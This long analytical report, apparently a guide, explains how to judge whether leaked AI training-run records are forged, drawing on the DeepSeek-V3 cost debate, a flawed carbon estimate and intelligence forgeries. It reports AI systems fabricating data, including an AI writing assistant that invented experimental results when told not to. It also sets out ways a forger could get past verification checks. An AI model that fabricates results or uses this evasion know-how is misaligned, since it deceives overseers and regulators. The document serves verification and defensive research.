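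That covers only one direction of the forward pass. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs similar exchanges. Epoch found that the total could easily exceed the 55 days the run supposedly took, so a checker who stopped there would have called the record impossible.

The estimate leaves out how DeepSeek reduced the traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the software sent each token to experts on at most four servers. Each server received one copy, which faster internal links passed on to the right chips. The software also sent the outgoing tokens in an 8-bit format, which halved their size. With these changes, sending the tokens takes about 3 days in the forward pass and returning the results takes about 6. Doubling the total to include the backward pass gives about 17 days. DeepSeek also had the chips compute while the data was moving, so most of those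 days need not have lengthened the run.

Epoch found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for this design. It attributed V3's strong performance to better methods.

### What later evidence added

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* appeared in May 2025, five months after the original V3 report, and includes measurements from training V3 on 2,048 chips with two network layouts. With the layout DeepSeek deployed, the chips processed 272.8 billion tokens per day at 19.926 seconds per step, which implies 62.91 million tokens per step. The original report gives a final batch size of 15,360 sequences, each about 4,000 tokens long. If the exact length was 4,096, a batch would contain 62,914,560 tokens, which matches to four digits. A company could have invented figures that agree, but it would have had to keep them consistent across two papers on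 different subjects.

The later paper reports an MFU of 39 to 44% of the BF16 peak, depending on how DeepSeek counted attention. The short formula, which leaves attention out, gives 35%. An MFU of 39% implies about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with the formula's 222 billion. Attention could plausibly account for the difference.

At 272.8 billion tokens per day, the whole run would take 2.667 million GPU-hours, only 0.1% more than DeepSeek reported. This match is suspiciously close because it leaves no time for breakdowns. At Meta's failure rate, a run of this size would have had about 50 interruptions, adding 0.7% to the total if each lasted ten minutes. DeepSeek's statement that it never rolled back the training refers to instability in the loss and does not rule out hardware failures.

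DeepSeek most likely multiplied a rounded speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours in its logs, since 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. The close match would therefore have been a poor reason to reject the record.

DeepSeek also published V3's weights. Epoch used the configuration file to confirm that the experts alone have about 654 billion parameters, close to the stated total of 671 billion. The Hopper pattern that Unemployment Labs found in the weights is consistent with H800s.

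DeepSeek's account is defensible, but outsiders have not confirmed how many tokens or chips the company used. At an MFU of 60% in BF16, the same GPU-hours would have been enough for about 26 trillion tokens. The checks therefore do not rule out a much larger run than DeepSeek described, though there is no evidence of one in the record.

### The argument about $5.6 million

Much of the criticism was about a different amount of money. The best-known objection came from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline figure wrong in *DeepSeek Debates* and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They also believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, shared about 50,000 Hopper chips.

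These estimates don't contradict the training record. A run on 2,048 chips would have used about 4% of such a fleet, and the rest could have done research, served customers or traded shares. DeepSeek had also written in its report that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called the numbers people were citing "not yet true", then added a note that this mostly referred to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had disclosed these exclusions.

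Interconnects estimated that pre-training experiments for DeepSeek V3 had used two to four times the reported compute, which would add about $11 to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Interconnects also estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, including staff and other computing. If a leaked DeepSeek budget showed $500 million, a checker comparing it with the $5.576 million reported for training V3 might conclude that one document was false, when both could be genuine.

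Patel and colleagues made a weaker inference when they took the lack of compute figures in DeepSeek's first paper on R1 as a sign that the company had more chips than it wanted to admit. The figures that DeepSeek later disclosed for R1-Zero come to about 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the total for V3's pre-training. Because the company under suspicion supplied these figures, they don't settle the question. But companies leave figures out of papers for many reasons, so the omission was little evidence of hidden chips.

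The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict that training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million. The GPU-hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's total, but the cost is only about half of DeepSeek's figure because the formulas assume a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour instead of $2. The match in GPU-hours is partly luck, because the paper applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters, although that rule came from experiments on dense models.

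Even reading the record correctly has proved difficult. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, describes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. A human reviewer marked it as correct. An AI checker noticed that this meant 2.788 billion, a thousand times too many, which would have taken 2,048 chips about 155 years. But it also wrongly said that DeepSeek's paper didn't give the $5.6 million figure, which is in that paper's first table.

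### An energy estimate that was 88 times too high

DeepSeek's critics mostly compared the wrong quantities. In 2019, experts made a different mistake when estimating another team's electricity use. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examined several language models and a project in which Google researchers used software to search through thousands of possible model designs. It estimated that the search had released 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the paper's figure for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

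Strubell and colleagues started with the 979 million training steps that Google had reported. Transformer big, a large translation model, had taken 84 hours to do 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. The server, including its chips, would draw about 1,515 watts, which they multiplied by a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centres at the time. The result was 656,347 kWh, which they converted to carbon dioxide emissions using the American average per kWh.

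The multiplication was correct, but the search had not used that model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explained that the Google team had tested its designs on a smaller task to save time and money, and had scaled up only the best ones. It had also used its own TPU chips in an efficient data centre. The corrections multiply:

| What the 2019 estimate got wrong | Too high by a factor of |
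|---|---|
| Size of the models tested | 2.3 |
| Amount of text per step | 8 |
| Efficiency of the chips | 3.3 |
| Efficiency of the data centre | 1.4 |
| Everything together | 88 |

Patterson and colleagues put the true emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which made the estimate by Strubell's team 88 times too high. The team's electricity estimate was too high by almost the same factor, at 656,347 kWh compared with about 7,500. Strubell's team had never claimed to know Google's hardware. They had modelled an average American data centre, and for that hypothetical case their estimate was 18.7 times too high.

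A consistency check could have caught the main mistake in 2019. The same table lists the search as taking 274,120 hours on eight P100s and 32,623 hours on one TPU. If both figures were right, one TPU would have done the work of 67 P100s, but Patterson and colleagues found that a TPU was only about four or five times as fast as a P100. The figures are inconsistent because Strubell and colleagues had based the TPU time on a smaller model. They then quoted the cost from the TPU line and the emissions from the P100 line.

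Patterson's team included the people who had run the search, so it had access to the records but also a reason to want a lower number. Nobody outside Google measured the electricity. The contradiction in the 2019 table is useful support because it doesn't depend on Google's word. The team also accepted some of the blame, writing that the details needed for a good estimate were scattered across several parts of the original paper.

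The mistaken figure spread widely. Patterson and colleagues complain that the press presented the emissions from a search through thousands of designs as the emissions from training one model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion parameters, reports that the developers tracked their emissions partly because people treated the 2019 figure as typical. Their emissions came to 31.73 tonnes, which the paper calls "almost exactly 10%" of the earlier estimate, though it is 11%.

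An error by a factor of 88 is unusual. A factor of about two is more typical when the estimator knows what the computers were doing. Patterson and colleagues also compared two online carbon calculators with their own figures for several models. One calculator's results were 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times.

If Google's electricity records had leaked in 2020, a checker relying on the published estimate would have found about 1% of the expected energy and probably called the records fake. The sample record's 9 GWh is a little under a third of the lowest credible figure. That gap is much smaller, but it is better evidence of a problem because the checker takes the chips and the duration from the record itself and the power per chip from measurements, and doesn't have to guess what kind of work the chips were doing.

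### The letters about uranium from Niger

Checks of this kind have also exposed false documents. In the early 2000s, Western intelligence agencies received reports, and later copies of letters, in which Niger appeared to agree to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. Iraq could have used the uranium in a nuclear weapons programme.

Analysts at the US State Department doubted the uranium sale before their government had the letters. Lichtblau's *2002 Memo Doubted Uranium Sale Claim* (2006), in The New York Times, describes a March 2002 assessment that listed the practical obstacles. Niger would have had to send 25 ten-ton lorries about 1,000 miles and across at least one border, which would have been hard to hide. Those lorries could carry only 250 tons in one trip, so the full amount would have needed twice as many.

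This check resembles testing whether a site had enough electricity for a training run. The check indicated that the sale was unlikely, but it couldn't show that the letters were forged, because officials can sign an agreement they can't carry out.

The evidence of forgery came from the documents themselves. The United States obtained copies in October 2002. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, a State Department analyst became suspicious because another paper in the bundle described a military alliance that included both Iraq and Iran, which had fought a long war with each other. That paper carried the same stamp as one of the uranium documents.

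The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq for the United Nations, received copies of the documents in February 2003. Its staff compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Hersh (2003) reported in *Who Lied to Whom?* that a letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. An IAEA official told him that a Google search would have found some of the errors.

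The minister's name is the same kind of evidence as a training log that lists a chip not yet on sale. A checker needs only a reliable list of dates, not a model of how governments or computers behave, and there are few innocent explanations for a mismatch. The lorry calculation was weaker because it depended on what Niger could be expected to do.

Exposing the letters as forgeries did not settle every related claim. The IAEA had rejected the specific sale described in the letters, but the British government had made the broader claim that Iraq sought uranium from Africa. An official inquiry led by Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that this claim rested on other intelligence and was well founded. Similarly, proving that someone forged the sample record would not prove that the developer had kept to the cap.

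### A graph whose units did not agree

In November 2012, the Associated Press published a graph that it said showed Iranian scientists calculating the force of a nuclear explosion. The graph came from officials of an unnamed country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. The graph had one curve for the power of the explosion over time and another for the energy released so far.

Those two quantities constrain each other, as the power and electricity figures in a training record do. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the area under the power curve should equal the final value of the energy curve. The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the curves disagreed by a factor of nearly a million. They concluded that the graph was the product of either "slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax".

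The error made the graph useless as evidence of competent weapons work, but it didn't show whether the graph was genuine or forged. One wrong unit, such as seconds instead of microseconds, can put a result off by a factor of about a million. A scientist preparing a slide in a hurry might make that mistake, and so might a forger who didn't understand the physics. Finding out which had happened would have required the original file, the calculation behind the graph or an account of how the officials obtained it.

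Correct units would not have made the curve much stronger evidence either. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress noted that similar curves appear in textbooks and online, so a correct version would have shown only that someone had access to such a curve.

### How well tests detect invented data

Single cases can't give an error rate, because people remember the striking ones. Researchers in psychology and medicine have come closer to one by applying tests to many datasets.

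Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, asked researchers to invent results for well-known psychology experiments and compared them with results from large projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same experiments. The first study used summary figures, such as averages, with 39 invented sets and 36 presumably genuine ones. The second used data for individual participants, with 28 invented datasets and 21 presumably genuine ones.

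Some tests worked much better than others:

- Invented results often showed effects that were too large, and looking for extreme effects separated the two groups fairly well.
- Tests of how much the figures varied also did fairly well on summary data, provided the researchers made the right assumptions about genuine variation.
- With individual data, the researchers could also test whether different measurements were related in the normal way, which worked well.
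- Tests of digits, which look for numbers that people favour when they make them up, did no better than chance.

For a training record, this suggests looking for odd final digits in the loss values would be a waste of time. Comparing the loss with the learning rate, or the step times with the power, is more promising because a forger has to invent several series that move together. Hartgerink and colleagues also advise comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same subject. They warn against using the tests automatically, because wrong assumptions can produce many false alarms.

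The experiment has limits. The forgers were researchers who each invented a small dataset for a study, with no career or treaty at stake. Someone forging a record to accuse an AI developer might spend months on it and test it against every published check.

In a larger study, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2021) examined 526 medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a line for every patient for some trials, but only the manuscript's summary tables for others. He called trials "zombie" if they contained so much false data that he considered them worthless.

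| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Judged to contain false data | Judged "zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary figures only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

Spreadsheets allow tests that summaries don't, such as looking for blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. But the comparison exaggerates their effect, because the journal asked for individual data when a trial already looked doubtful, and later for all trials from certain countries, so the two groups of trials were different to begin with. One person also made all the judgements, and in most cases nobody independently established whether he was right. The 44% therefore doesn't measure the share of medical trials that are false or the accuracy of his method.

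Even so, a difference between 2% and 44% is hard to explain by selection alone. Closer inspection of the detailed data would probably have revealed problems in many of the trials that looked sound in summary. The sample record is also a summary, with one line each for the run's duration, electricity and cost, so its passing several checks should carry less weight than a raw log passing the same checks.

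### Forgeries made by a language model

Forgers can now have a language model invent the numbers for them. In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research* (2023), Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4 to produce data for a fictitious trial of two kinds of cornea transplant and told it which one should do better. GPT-4 produced records for 300 patients with the requested result, although a real trial had found the two operations about equally good.

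The journal *Nature* then asked two specialists at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the dataset. They found that some patients' recorded sex didn't match their names, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that measurements of the same eyes before and after surgery were unrelated. Hartgerink and colleagues had found that checking for missing relationships like this last one worked well as a test.

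Taloni and colleagues later tried to remove such traces. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025) describes 12 datasets that a newer model, GPT-4o, generated from simple instructions. The researchers ran 304 tests on them and found signs of fabrication in 103, or 34%. The signs included first appointments at weekends and ages that didn't match the dates of birth.

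They then gave the model detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes and made 12 more datasets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests (about 5%) raised an alarm, and four datasets passed every test. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, genuine data would have produced about 15 alarms.

The researchers used the same tests to find the mistakes and to judge the improved versions, so different tests might have caught more of those versions. But a forger can also use the checks for training records to find and fix mistakes, since the formulas are public and a program can apply them to a draft in seconds. Success against careless forgeries is therefore little evidence of how well a published check will work against people who have read it. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4o, so the results probably understate what a forger could do now.

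### No published test on forged training records

Nobody appears to have published a test in which checkers tried to tell forged AI training records from genuine ones. Studies of related problems leave out at least one part of the task. Erben and colleagues compared two estimates of compute for 23 models, but included no forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise disguised training from real chip readings, and Choi and colleagues tested attacks on records that came with checkpoints. The leaked account of GPT-4 passes the compute check, but OpenAI has never said whether the account is accurate, so that result can't be counted as right or wrong.

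The error rates of the checks for training records are therefore unknown. The spread that Erben and colleagues found between honest estimates helps set tolerances, but it can't be used to estimate how many forgeries would fall within them.

Researchers could run the missing experiment much as Hartgerink and colleagues ran theirs. They would ask engineers to invent records of large training runs, offer a reward for those that escaped detection, and mix them with genuine records that developers had agreed to share. Checkers would judge each record without knowing how many were false. The forgers should include people who have trained large models, since a real accusation could come from an employee with that experience.

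Genuine records would be the harder part to collect. Few developers publish enough detail to apply every check, and checkers might recognise famous runs such as Meta's. The researchers would need to obtain unpublished records, or change names and dates in published ones without introducing contradictions. A small collection would leave a wide margin of error in the results.

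## What a careful forger can satisfy and what remains hard

When a test's error rates haven't been measured, a checker can judge it by how much work it would make for a forger. A forger can choose some of a training record's figures freely, and the checks then restrict the others. The sample record is short enough to count the figures in each group.

### Count the free choices

The record has ten figures: parameters, tokens, steps, batch size, chips, start date, duration, interruptions, electricity and invoice total. Five relationships from the earlier checks connect them, so a forger can choose five figures, such as the parameters, tokens, batch size, chips and start date, and calculate the rest.

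| Figure | Calculated from | Values that would pass | Sample record (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Tokens ÷ batch size | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Duration | Parameters, tokens, chips and an MFU of 20–60% | 46–137 days | 80 days |
| Invoice total | Chips, duration and $1.80–3.00 per GPU-hour | $57–94 million | $62.9 million |
| Electricity | Chips, duration, measured power and PUE | 31–44 GWh | 9 GWh |
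| Interruptions | Chips, duration and published failure rates | About 380–1,000 | None |

Only the number of steps has to be exact. The sample record fails in the last two of its ten rows, and changing those two entries would fix it.

Because the formulas are public, internal checks mainly catch forgers who don't know them or are in a hurry. A forger who guessed the electricity use at somewhere between 3 and 300 GWh, with 3 to 30 as likely as 30 to 300, would land in the credible range about 8% of the time. A forger who multiplied the GPU-hours by the power per chip would pass every time.

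Asking for more detail adds relationships that the records must satisfy. For example, 600 interruptions of ten minutes each would take 100 hours of the 80 days, so the steps would have to average about 6.55 seconds instead of 6.9. A forger who added the interruptions but left the step times alone would produce an inconsistent record. But a program can calculate a million log lines from the same few choices, so the number of relationships matters less than whether the forger knows about each one and has the information to satisfy it.

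### Help from language models

A forger with little training in the subject can now use a language model to find and apply the formulas. A question such as how much electricity 16,384 H100s use in 80 days is ordinary engineering, so the model is unlikely to refuse it. Models sometimes comply even with openly dishonest requests. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test in which all 13 models could help a user commit academic fraud or produce junk science, though Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests.

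Fabricated results can be convincing. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 fake research papers with tables of invented results. In a small pilot, three doctoral students in computer science rated 25 of the fake tables and 25 real ones. Judging by their ratings, they would have picked the fake from a pair of one fake and one real table about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

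Software did much better, but only on fakes like those it had learned from. The researchers' detector caught 93% of GPT-4o's papers while wrongly flagging about 5% of the real ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 22% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2. A detector for forged training logs would probably have the same problem, because forgers can switch to a model that its developers haven't seen.

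Language models sometimes contradict themselves in long documents, but a forger can have a conventional program decide the facts. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes invented company records for testing software that looks for disloyal employees. A conventional program decides what happened and produces the logs, and a language model writes only the prose, which prevents contradictions between documents. In *Chimera* (2025), language models simulated three organisations, and experts rated the resulting logins, emails, web histories and file operations about as realistic as a dataset from real people. Office logs are easier to imitate than the logs of a training run, which also have to agree with the physics of the hardware, but splitting the work between a program and a language model would work for both.

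Asking a language model whether a record is genuine is a poor defence. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often noticed integrity problems in fabricated papers but recommended accepting them anyway. In one setup for detecting the fabrications, OpenAI's o3 flagged 82% of them but also 45% of the genuine papers, while two other models flagged none of the fabrications. Newer models may do better, but using a model for specific calculations would be safer than asking for its overall opinion.

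Language models can also put false figures into an honest source's record. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI writing assistant that made up experimental results when feedback called for experiments it had no data on. It still tended to do this when told not to, unless it had enough correct information about the real experiments. An employee who asks such an assistant to turn scattered notes into a neat summary could therefore send investigators invented figures without knowing it. The source should keep the original notes, because comparing them with the summary would reveal the invented figures.

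### Four kinds of false record

A forger can make a false record by calculating figures that agree, changing what a genuine record refers to, or supplying too little information to test.

| Kind of false record | Cost | Knowledge needed | Checks it can pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures calculated to agree | Hours for a summary, much longer for a raw log | Public formulas, plus experience of large runs for a raw log | Internal checks and comparisons with public facts | Other people's records, or patterns the forger didn't know about |
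| Genuine record of another run, relabelled | Mostly the cost of obtaining the record | Details about the accused developer | Nearly every technical check | Traces of the original developer |
| Genuine run with one fact changed | Small, for someone who has the record | What the agreement forbids | Every check that doesn't involve the changed fact | Contracts, dated copies or staff |
| Record too thin to test | Almost nothing | Almost none | Any check whose figures are missing | Only evidence from elsewhere |

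Suppose a former employee of one developer takes the log of a large run, replaces the company's name with a rival's and sends it to the overseer. The losses, step times and breakdowns would agree with each other, including in ways that neither the forger nor the checker knows about. The forger's main difficulty is finding a suitable log. The accusation requires a run of more than 10^25 FLOP, and openly documented projects such as Apertus fall below that. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is large enough, but Meta's paper doesn't include the raw log. A forger who scaled up the figures from a smaller run would have to make them consistent again.

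A forger can make a lawful run look like a violation by changing only its dates. Suppose the cap took effect on 1 January 2025 and the developer had finished the run the month before. Moving every date forward by three months would leave the compute, electricity and losses unchanged. Software release dates would be little help in detecting the change, because every version in the log would already have been released by its new date, and old versions stay in use. A repeated hour might still expose a careless forger. Most American clocks went back an hour on 3 November 2024, so a log in local time that covered that night would repeat an hour. After the change of dates, the repeated hour would fall in February, when those clocks don't change.

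A false owner or purpose can be even harder to spot. A cloud company might record a customer's run as its own. If the agreement exempted certain kinds of research, changing the project's name might be enough to make a covered run look exempt.

Scaling-law tests can't detect a relabelled or misdescribed run, because a real model produced the loss curve. The formulas relate loss to parameters, tokens and learning rates, not to who trained the model, when or why, so a checker could fit them to the curve perfectly and still accuse the wrong company.

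A thin record avoids the same tests by leaving out the losses. At the extreme, it could be a one-page memo with only the claim that the company trained a model above the cap in the spring. An honest source might send the same memo out of fear or because a whistleblower programme forbids copying files. The lack of detail is therefore not a sign of forgery, but passing the few remaining checks does little to show that the memo is genuine.

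### What remains hard to fake

A forger can't easily control facts held by other people. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' work for billing and monitoring, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use it to check what developers report. The same data could test an accusation. If the developer in the sample record had rented its chips, the provider would know whether the developer had 16,384 H100s on a fast network for 80 days. The provider may not know exactly what ran on them, but it can estimate the most compute the customer could have used. If that maximum was below 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP, the run described in the record didn't happen on that cluster.

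This evidence has gaps. Erben and colleagues note that the developer and the cloud company may be closely linked or even the same firm, and that a developer could split a run between providers. They also estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which would make it hard for a European regulator to obtain the records.

A forger may also not know details that the developer keeps private, such as how it names its servers, which time zone its logs use or which tokeniser it used at the time. But the checker may not know them either, and the developer has an obvious reason to deny that a damaging detail is correct. The checker may need help from former employees, or documents that the developer supplied before it learned of the accusation. A forger who used to work for the developer will know many of the details, though perhaps not what changed after they left.

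A large volume of data is easier to forge than it looks. One reading per second from each chip in the sample record would produce 113 billion readings over 80 days, but a program could generate them all. Making the readings fit with everything else that happened at the site is harder. For example, a server that fails repeatedly might appear in the run log, the power readings, the repair team's messages and a complaint to the supplier, and the people who wrote the messages and the complaint would have different views of the problem.

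Genuine records also contain activity unrelated to the training run. *SLS-Bench* (2026) describes invented logs of computer failures, based on reports of real incidents, and compares them with real logs from 14 systems. By design, it simulates only the parts of each system involved in the failure and leaves out the background noise of everyday operation. A forger in a hurry might do the same and produce a log in which every line concerns the training run. But an honest source who copied only the relevant lines would produce the same kind of log, so the checker would need an unedited stretch of the original.

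A forger can struggle to answer unexpected questions consistently. Shavit points out that a developer has to commit to its account of a training run before learning how inspectors will test it. Inspectors can collect tests that they don't publish, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. This favours a checker who gets the whole record before asking questions. The checker loses this advantage if the source can see every planned test before sending anything.

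However, a failure to answer doesn't prove forgery. An engineer who worked on storage may not know the learning rate, and someone who has left the company can't go back for another file. The best questions are about things the source would know if their account of their job were true.

### Whether a complete forgery costs as much as a real run

Some verification methods rely on the idea that a sufficiently detailed forgery would cost about as much as the training it describes. Keita and Homan (2026) propose in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that researchers use software that monitors an experiment and sends a fingerprint of the results to an independent service, which signs it. They argue that a cheat, who now needs only a text editor to invent results, would then have to run real computation or tamper with the operating system.

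Keita and Homan are promoting their own tool for this, K-Veritas, but they acknowledge that it can't stop someone who controls the operating system's core or the hardware. A program could also keep the chips busy while printing results chosen in advance. For the sample record, doing this on every chip for 80 days would use the same 31.5 million GPU-hours as training the model but require far less skill. A tool like K-Veritas also has to be running during the original training, so it can't authenticate a leaked log from a developer that didn't use it.

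Forging ordinary logs and loss curves costs far less than training the model. A forger can calculate the values and get realistic noise from a small run. Renting eight H100s for a day would cost about $400 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $62.9 million for the run in the sample record. Writing a convincing log might take an experienced engineer weeks, and adding more detail would take longer, but even a year's salary would be a small fraction of the cost of the run.

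The claim is much closer to the truth when a checker can re-run the training between any two checkpoints. Each checkpoint then has to follow from the one before, and nobody knows a cheap way to produce such a sequence for a model of this size. A forger could do most of the training and fake the rest, but the savings would be small:

| Segments the checker tests at random | Share of the run that must be genuine for an even chance of escaping | Cost of that share for the sample record (invented) |
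|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | $50 million |
| 29 | 98% | $61 million |

Experiments on small models suggest that convincing weights are harder to forge than a loss curve. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made up some checkpoints instead of training them and found that the loss curve could still look normal, but the false checkpoints failed the test for familiarity with recent training text. They estimate that their tests would cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. For the sample record, that would be roughly $800,000.

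"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" used a model with only 124 million parameters for its main experiments, and it doesn't claim to have tried every attack. It warns that a combination of attacks might escape tests that would catch each one separately. Small amounts of undeclared data could also go unnoticed, and the full method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

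A forger also avoids the high cost by using checkpoints from a model somebody else has already trained. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on Pythia, a family of open models whose developer published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. A forger could download these and put another company's name on them. The Pythia models they tested had at most 1 billion parameters, too few to pass for the model in the sample record. The checkpoints of a large secret model would be much more useful to a forger, but much harder to get.

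### A forger with its own cluster

A government that already owned enough chips could do the whole training run itself. If 16,384 of its H100s would otherwise be idle, the main extra expense would be electricity, at about $2.5 million to $3.5 million. It could then hand over authentic logs, power readings and weights and attribute them to a rival developer. Every technical check could pass, including a re-run of any segment, because the training would have happened.

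Shavit considers opponents with this kind of budget, but his are developers or governments hiding their own runs, and he assumes they might pay double the original cost of training to avoid being caught. A false accuser has a harder task in one respect, because someone hiding a real run knows what happened and needs to change only part of the account, while the accuser has to attribute a run to a company that didn't do it.

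The government would still have to deal with the accused company's own evidence. The company's data centre has its own electricity meter, its suppliers keep their own books, and its staff know what they were working on. A state might bribe witnesses, break into computers or plant files, but each step involves another person who could talk or another system that could record it. The evidence also has to be independent of the government making the accusation. If the accused company is in the same country, that government may control the utility, the tax office and the court that certifies their records.

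Time also limits a forger, because repeating the run in the sample record would take about 80 days even with the same number of chips. So a government that had prepared only documents couldn't produce matching weights within a week of being asked, unless it already had a suitable model.

Most forgers, including governments, would have little reason to go this far. A forged record has to pass only the checks investigators actually make, so a spreadsheet is enough if they look only at summary figures. If the aim is to cause a political row, the record may need to hold up for only a few days.

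### Mistakes added on purpose

Figures that agree too precisely can expose a forgery. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) had a language model write programs to generate readings from an electrical circuit, then compared them with real measurements. The real values typically deviated from the expected relationship between voltage, current and resistance by about 0.006 ohms, because instruments are imperfect. The generated values deviated by about 5 × 10^-17 ohms, roughly the size of a computer's rounding error. Giving the model the full experimental procedure didn't make its readings realistic. They then stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the real circuit behaved differently.

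Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training text. One circuit is too little evidence for such a broad claim, and a forger who had read the paper would know to add measurement error. The fake tables that Huang and colleagues studied were also too neat, with more repeated values, smoother progressions and fewer decimal places than real ones. A forger could correct those features too. The detector was less successful with GPT-5.2, which suggests that neatness is already becoming a less reliable clue.

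Honest records can be just as neat, as DeepSeek's GPU-hours were. A checker who treated every exact match as suspicious would wrongly accuse many people who had simply calculated their figures.

Believable mistakes are harder to add than random ones because real mistakes have causes. For example, if the person who apparently miscounted the processors in the Noor language model's energy figure had also prepared the project's budget, the same miscount might appear there. A forger who changed a few digits would leave no such pattern. Noise also has causes, such as hot weather or a blocked network link, that affect groups of chips together.

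A skilled forger could invent a cause for an error and apply it throughout the record, so an error that looks natural doesn't prove the record is authentic, just as a perfect match doesn't prove it was forged. The error becomes useful evidence when someone else can confirm its cause. If the log lists a power cut on 2 February as the cause of a three-hour gap, the utility should know whether the power went off.

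## Weigh the results and choose what to ask for next

The sample record passes the compute and invoice checks but fails the electricity and interruption checks. How far this should change an overseer's mind depends on how often genuine records would give the same results and how often forged ones would. People tend to forget to ask about the forged ones. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a paper on detecting military deception, gives the hypothetical example of analysts who detect krypton gas in a country, associate it with uranium enrichment and conclude that the country has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the analysts should have asked how often they would find it where nobody was enriching uranium.

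### Calculate a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the record is genuine, divided by its probability if the record is forged. A genuine record is one that describes a run the developer carried out. A ratio above 1 supports the record, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. In the CIA training text *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) compares evidence with a ratio of 1 to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

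The ratio updates a belief through Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are assumptions. Before testing, the checker thinks the record has a 30% chance of being genuine, or odds of 3 to 7 (0.43). The checker treats all the checks as one test, which a record passes only if it fails none of them. Genuine records pass 80% of the time, careful forgeries 60% and careless forgeries 5%. Half of forgeries are careful, so forgeries overall pass 32.5% of the time.

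The likelihood ratio for a pass is 80 ÷ 32.5, or 2.46, which raises the odds that the record is genuine to 1.05, a 51% chance. For a failure, the ratio is 20 ÷ 67.5, or 0.30, and the chance falls to 11%. Counting records gives the same answer for a pass. Out of 2,000 records, 480 of the 600 genuine ones would pass, along with 455 of the 1,400 forgeries, so 51% of the passing records would be genuine.

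| Share of forgers who are careful (assumed) | Ratio for a pass | Chance genuine after a pass | Ratio for a failure | Chance genuine after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 87% | 0.21 | 8% |
| Half | 2.46 | 51% | 0.30 | 11% |
| All | 1.33 | 36% | 0.50 | 18% |

How much a pass should raise confidence in a record depends mostly on who might have made it. If the likely forger is a government or a former engineer, the last row applies, and a pass only raises the chance that the record is genuine from 30% to 36%. Heuer warns against treating a lack of signs as a reason to rule out deception, since a well-planned deception would leave few.

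What a failure means depends more on how often genuine records fail. Suppose half the forgers are careful. If only 5% of genuine records failed, a record that failed would have a 3% chance of being genuine. That chance would rise to 20% if 40% of genuine records failed.

### Where the probabilities come from

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) recommends in its guideline on reporting evidence that examiners assign these probabilities, at least to within a factor of ten, before they look at the items. This makes the findings less likely to influence the probabilities. Examiners should then try other values to see how much the ratio changes.

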